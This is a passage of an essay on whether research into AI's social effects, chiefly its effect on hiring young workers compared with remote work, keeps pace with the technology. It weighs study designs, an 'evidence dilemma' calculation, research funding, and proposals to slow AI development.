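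To tell whether AI or remote work is slowing the hiring of young people, economists can learn most from jobs where the two explanations predict different outcomes. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but can't easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. If remote work were the only cause, employers should still be hiring young tellers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth for young people in the more exposed occupations whether or not they could do the work at home, which supports the AI explanation. But few occupations are high on one measure and low on the other, so the comparison relies on a small and unusual set of jobs.

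Another problem is that students may choose different jobs because of AI. Following college majors instead of occupations avoids this. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) measures each major's exposure from the jobs its graduates took before AI tools spread, so later job choices can't affect the measure. But majors that lead to exposed jobs probably also lead to remote ones, so this design would still need a separate measure of remote work.

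Comparing firms seems more direct. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms. Entry-level headcount grew by 12 per cent in the two years after adoption at the firms that invested most in AI. But a growing company has more money for both software and staff, so AI may not have caused the hiring.

An AI company could deal with that by running a randomised trial, offering free agents to a random half of several thousand interested firms and comparing how many young people each half hired. The trial would take a year or two and would still miss effects on everyone else. If the firms with agents took customers from their competitors, and the competitors then hired fewer juniors, AI could appear to create jobs in the trial even though the total number of jobs fell.

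Governments could improve the evidence sooner by linking tax records of workers' jobs and pay to surveys of how much their employers use AI and remote work. This wouldn't prove whether AI or remote work caused changes in jobs and pay, but it would largely end the argument about whose sample represents the economy.

AI agents could help with part of this work. They could link the records and run every reasonable version of both teams' methods, which might show which choices produce the different answers. They couldn't tell from those runs whether a degree is a channel for AI's effect or a separate cause. They would also need permission to use private payroll records, and would have to wait until next year's graduates start work to get data on their jobs.

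AI changes while economists wait to observe its effects. Suppose companies release a new kind of AI every year, and economists need two years to observe how one kind affects hiring and another year to analyse the results. Their published findings would then describe AI from three generations ago. Even if AI agents made the analysis instant, the findings would describe AI from two generations ago.

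Understanding of AI's effect on jobs has fallen behind the technology, but economists have still learned a good deal. By mid-2026 they could rule out mass job losses in the payroll data and narrow the likely damage to the hiring of the youngest workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, cites studies from Denmark and the United States that also found no clear effect on overall employment. A single question can't establish that understanding of social consequences generally falls behind, especially a question that attracts so much attention because it is hard to resolve.

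### Whether ignorance is the obstacle

Ogburn's own example fits the third premise poorly. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, so Americans had decades to see how such a system worked before most states adopted one. New York's highest court still struck down the state's first compulsory law in 1911. Some of the delay came from conflicts over who should pay and what the constitution allowed, and better research on factory accidents might not have shortened it much.

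In response to this objection, Tomasik accepts that economic competition and power politics determine much of the future, and that lobbyists, donors and popularity ratings constrain political leaders. But he argues that ideas still influence voters and donors, and that leaders have some freedom to act on their beliefs. On this view, research is one influence among several, which is a weaker claim than the third premise.

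Interests and ignorance can also reinforce each other. An AI company that doesn't want to pay for retraining can point to studies that identify remote work as the cause, and nobody can show that the company is wrong as long as the evidence is disputed. Clearer evidence would take away that excuse, even though the company would still not want to pay.

The right policy also depends on the cause. Lambert and Schindler think that if the main problem is remote work, companies can largely solve it by learning to train and supervise people at a distance, but if it is AI, governments would need more drastic measures. Preparing for the wrong cause could waste years, and a slow start to a career can reduce a graduate's earnings long afterwards.

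Slow institutions are another obstacle. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello to another tree. If he is right, a government could understand the effects of AI well and still act too late.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments often have to make decisions about AI before they understand its social consequences. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this an "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early on weak evidence may choose a policy that proves useless or harmful, but if they wait for strong evidence, the damage may already have happened.

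A simplified calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a programme for young workers costs $1 billion and prevents $10 billion of harm if AI is the cause of their difficulties, but nothing if it isn't. The government could start now, or wait a year for a study that will settle the question, by which time the programme can prevent only $8 billion. If $p$ is the probability that AI is the cause, the expected gains in billions are

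$$\text{act now: } 10p - 1 \qquad\qquad \text{wait: } p(8-1) = 7p$$

Starting now is better if $p$ is more than a third. If waiting meant that only $2 billion of harm could still be prevented, that threshold would fall to a ninth. Officials can therefore decide before the dispute is settled, as long as they have a rough probability and some idea of how quickly the damage becomes permanent. Faster social research would still help by shortening the wait.

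Some policies work whatever the cause of unemployment. Unemployment benefit supports a graduate whether she lost her chance of a job to AI or to remote work. The economists whom NPR interviewed disagreed about how much AI is affecting jobs now, but all of them had signed "We Must Act Now", an open letter warning of a very large economic change. Sixteen Nobel laureates joined the call, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. But agreeing to prepare is much easier than agreeing on a particular tax or benefit, and the missing evidence matters most in the choice between policies.

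The fourth premise, that the lag does serious harm, also depends on whether people can undo their mistakes. A government can repeal a badly designed hiring subsidy within a year or two, but it can't restore the early career years a generation has lost. Tomasik worries most about technologies whose misuse would do permanent damage to everyone. The case for understanding a technology in advance is strongest for these, but they are also the hardest to study because nobody can wait to see what happens.

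### Whether social knowledge can keep up

AI may speed up social research as well. Economists already use coding agents more than most other researchers do, and historians can transcribe documents that would previously have taken too much work to read. But even if AI tripled the pace of both technical and social research, elections, court cases and school years would take as long as before. Institutions would have three times as much to respond to each year, and better research would only partly help them keep up.

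Technical progress also produces social knowledge directly. Economists can follow millions of workers month by month only because employers have computerised their payrolls. Tomasik gives the example of the internet, which made Wikipedia possible. Research therefore does not divide neatly into a technical half that creates danger and a social half that reduces it. An advance in databases may do more for economics than another theory of the labour market. But even with better data, economists must still decide what to compare, as the dispute over young workers shows.

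### Proposed responses

One response is to direct more AI and money towards forecasting, policy research and tools for reasoning. Tomasik's essay lists suggestions from Shulman, including forecasting tournaments, prediction markets and "science courts", where experts would argue a disputed question before judges. Tomasik adds broader education in the humanities and social sciences. But a tool that helps a ministry predict unemployment can also help a chip company predict which design will sell. Tomasik points out that better forecasting would indirectly speed up technology, and that armed forces could use it in an arms race.

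Research on a specific social effect is harder to use for other purposes. A study of how AI affects junior hiring, for example, is useful mainly to people who care about that issue. Governments could pay for such studies before they introduce a policy, and AI companies could help by releasing new tools to randomly chosen customers first and letting outside economists compare the results. Most government uses of AI so far help with sorting and drafting text, which does little to answer questions about social effects.

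Governments spend much more on technical research than on social research. In the 2023 financial year the US National Science Foundation, a major funder of basic research, spent roughly $300 million through its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences. That was about 3 per cent of its budget, and less than a third of what it spent on computer science. The real imbalance is smaller, because social research needs less equipment and relies on surveys that other agencies pay for, including the two that economists used to study young workers. Still, an extra $100 million would have increased the social science budget by a third and the foundation's total by about 1 per cent. If the dispute over young workers is typical, governments would learn more by spending that money on linked records and randomised trials than on more analyses of existing data.

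The other response is to slow down technical development. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a report recommending that the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Development would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one, partly to give governments enough time to work out their policies. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also called for a slower pace. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination, and international cooperation.

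Slowing AI development could make studies of its social effects less out of date, which better research alone can't do. If companies released a new kind of AI every three years instead of every year, a three-year study would describe the previous generation instead of one from three generations ago. But this would help only if governments used the extra time to act. American states had about 40 years to respond to factory accidents, and most of them didn't act in that time. Slower development would also delay any medicines and other benefits AI might bring.

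It also matters who slows down. Tomasik warns that if only the more careful people stop to think, others will develop the technology first, so he wants all countries to take part. He thinks it is easy to overstate this worry about countries, because most civilian technology crosses borders anyway. The problem is probably more serious between companies, since a customer can switch to a competitor's model in an afternoon. Amodei knows the technology well, but he also runs a company whose competitors would have to agree to slow down.

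Even a slowdown that everyone respected might do little at first for young people looking for work, because employers would keep adopting existing models, which many are still learning to use.
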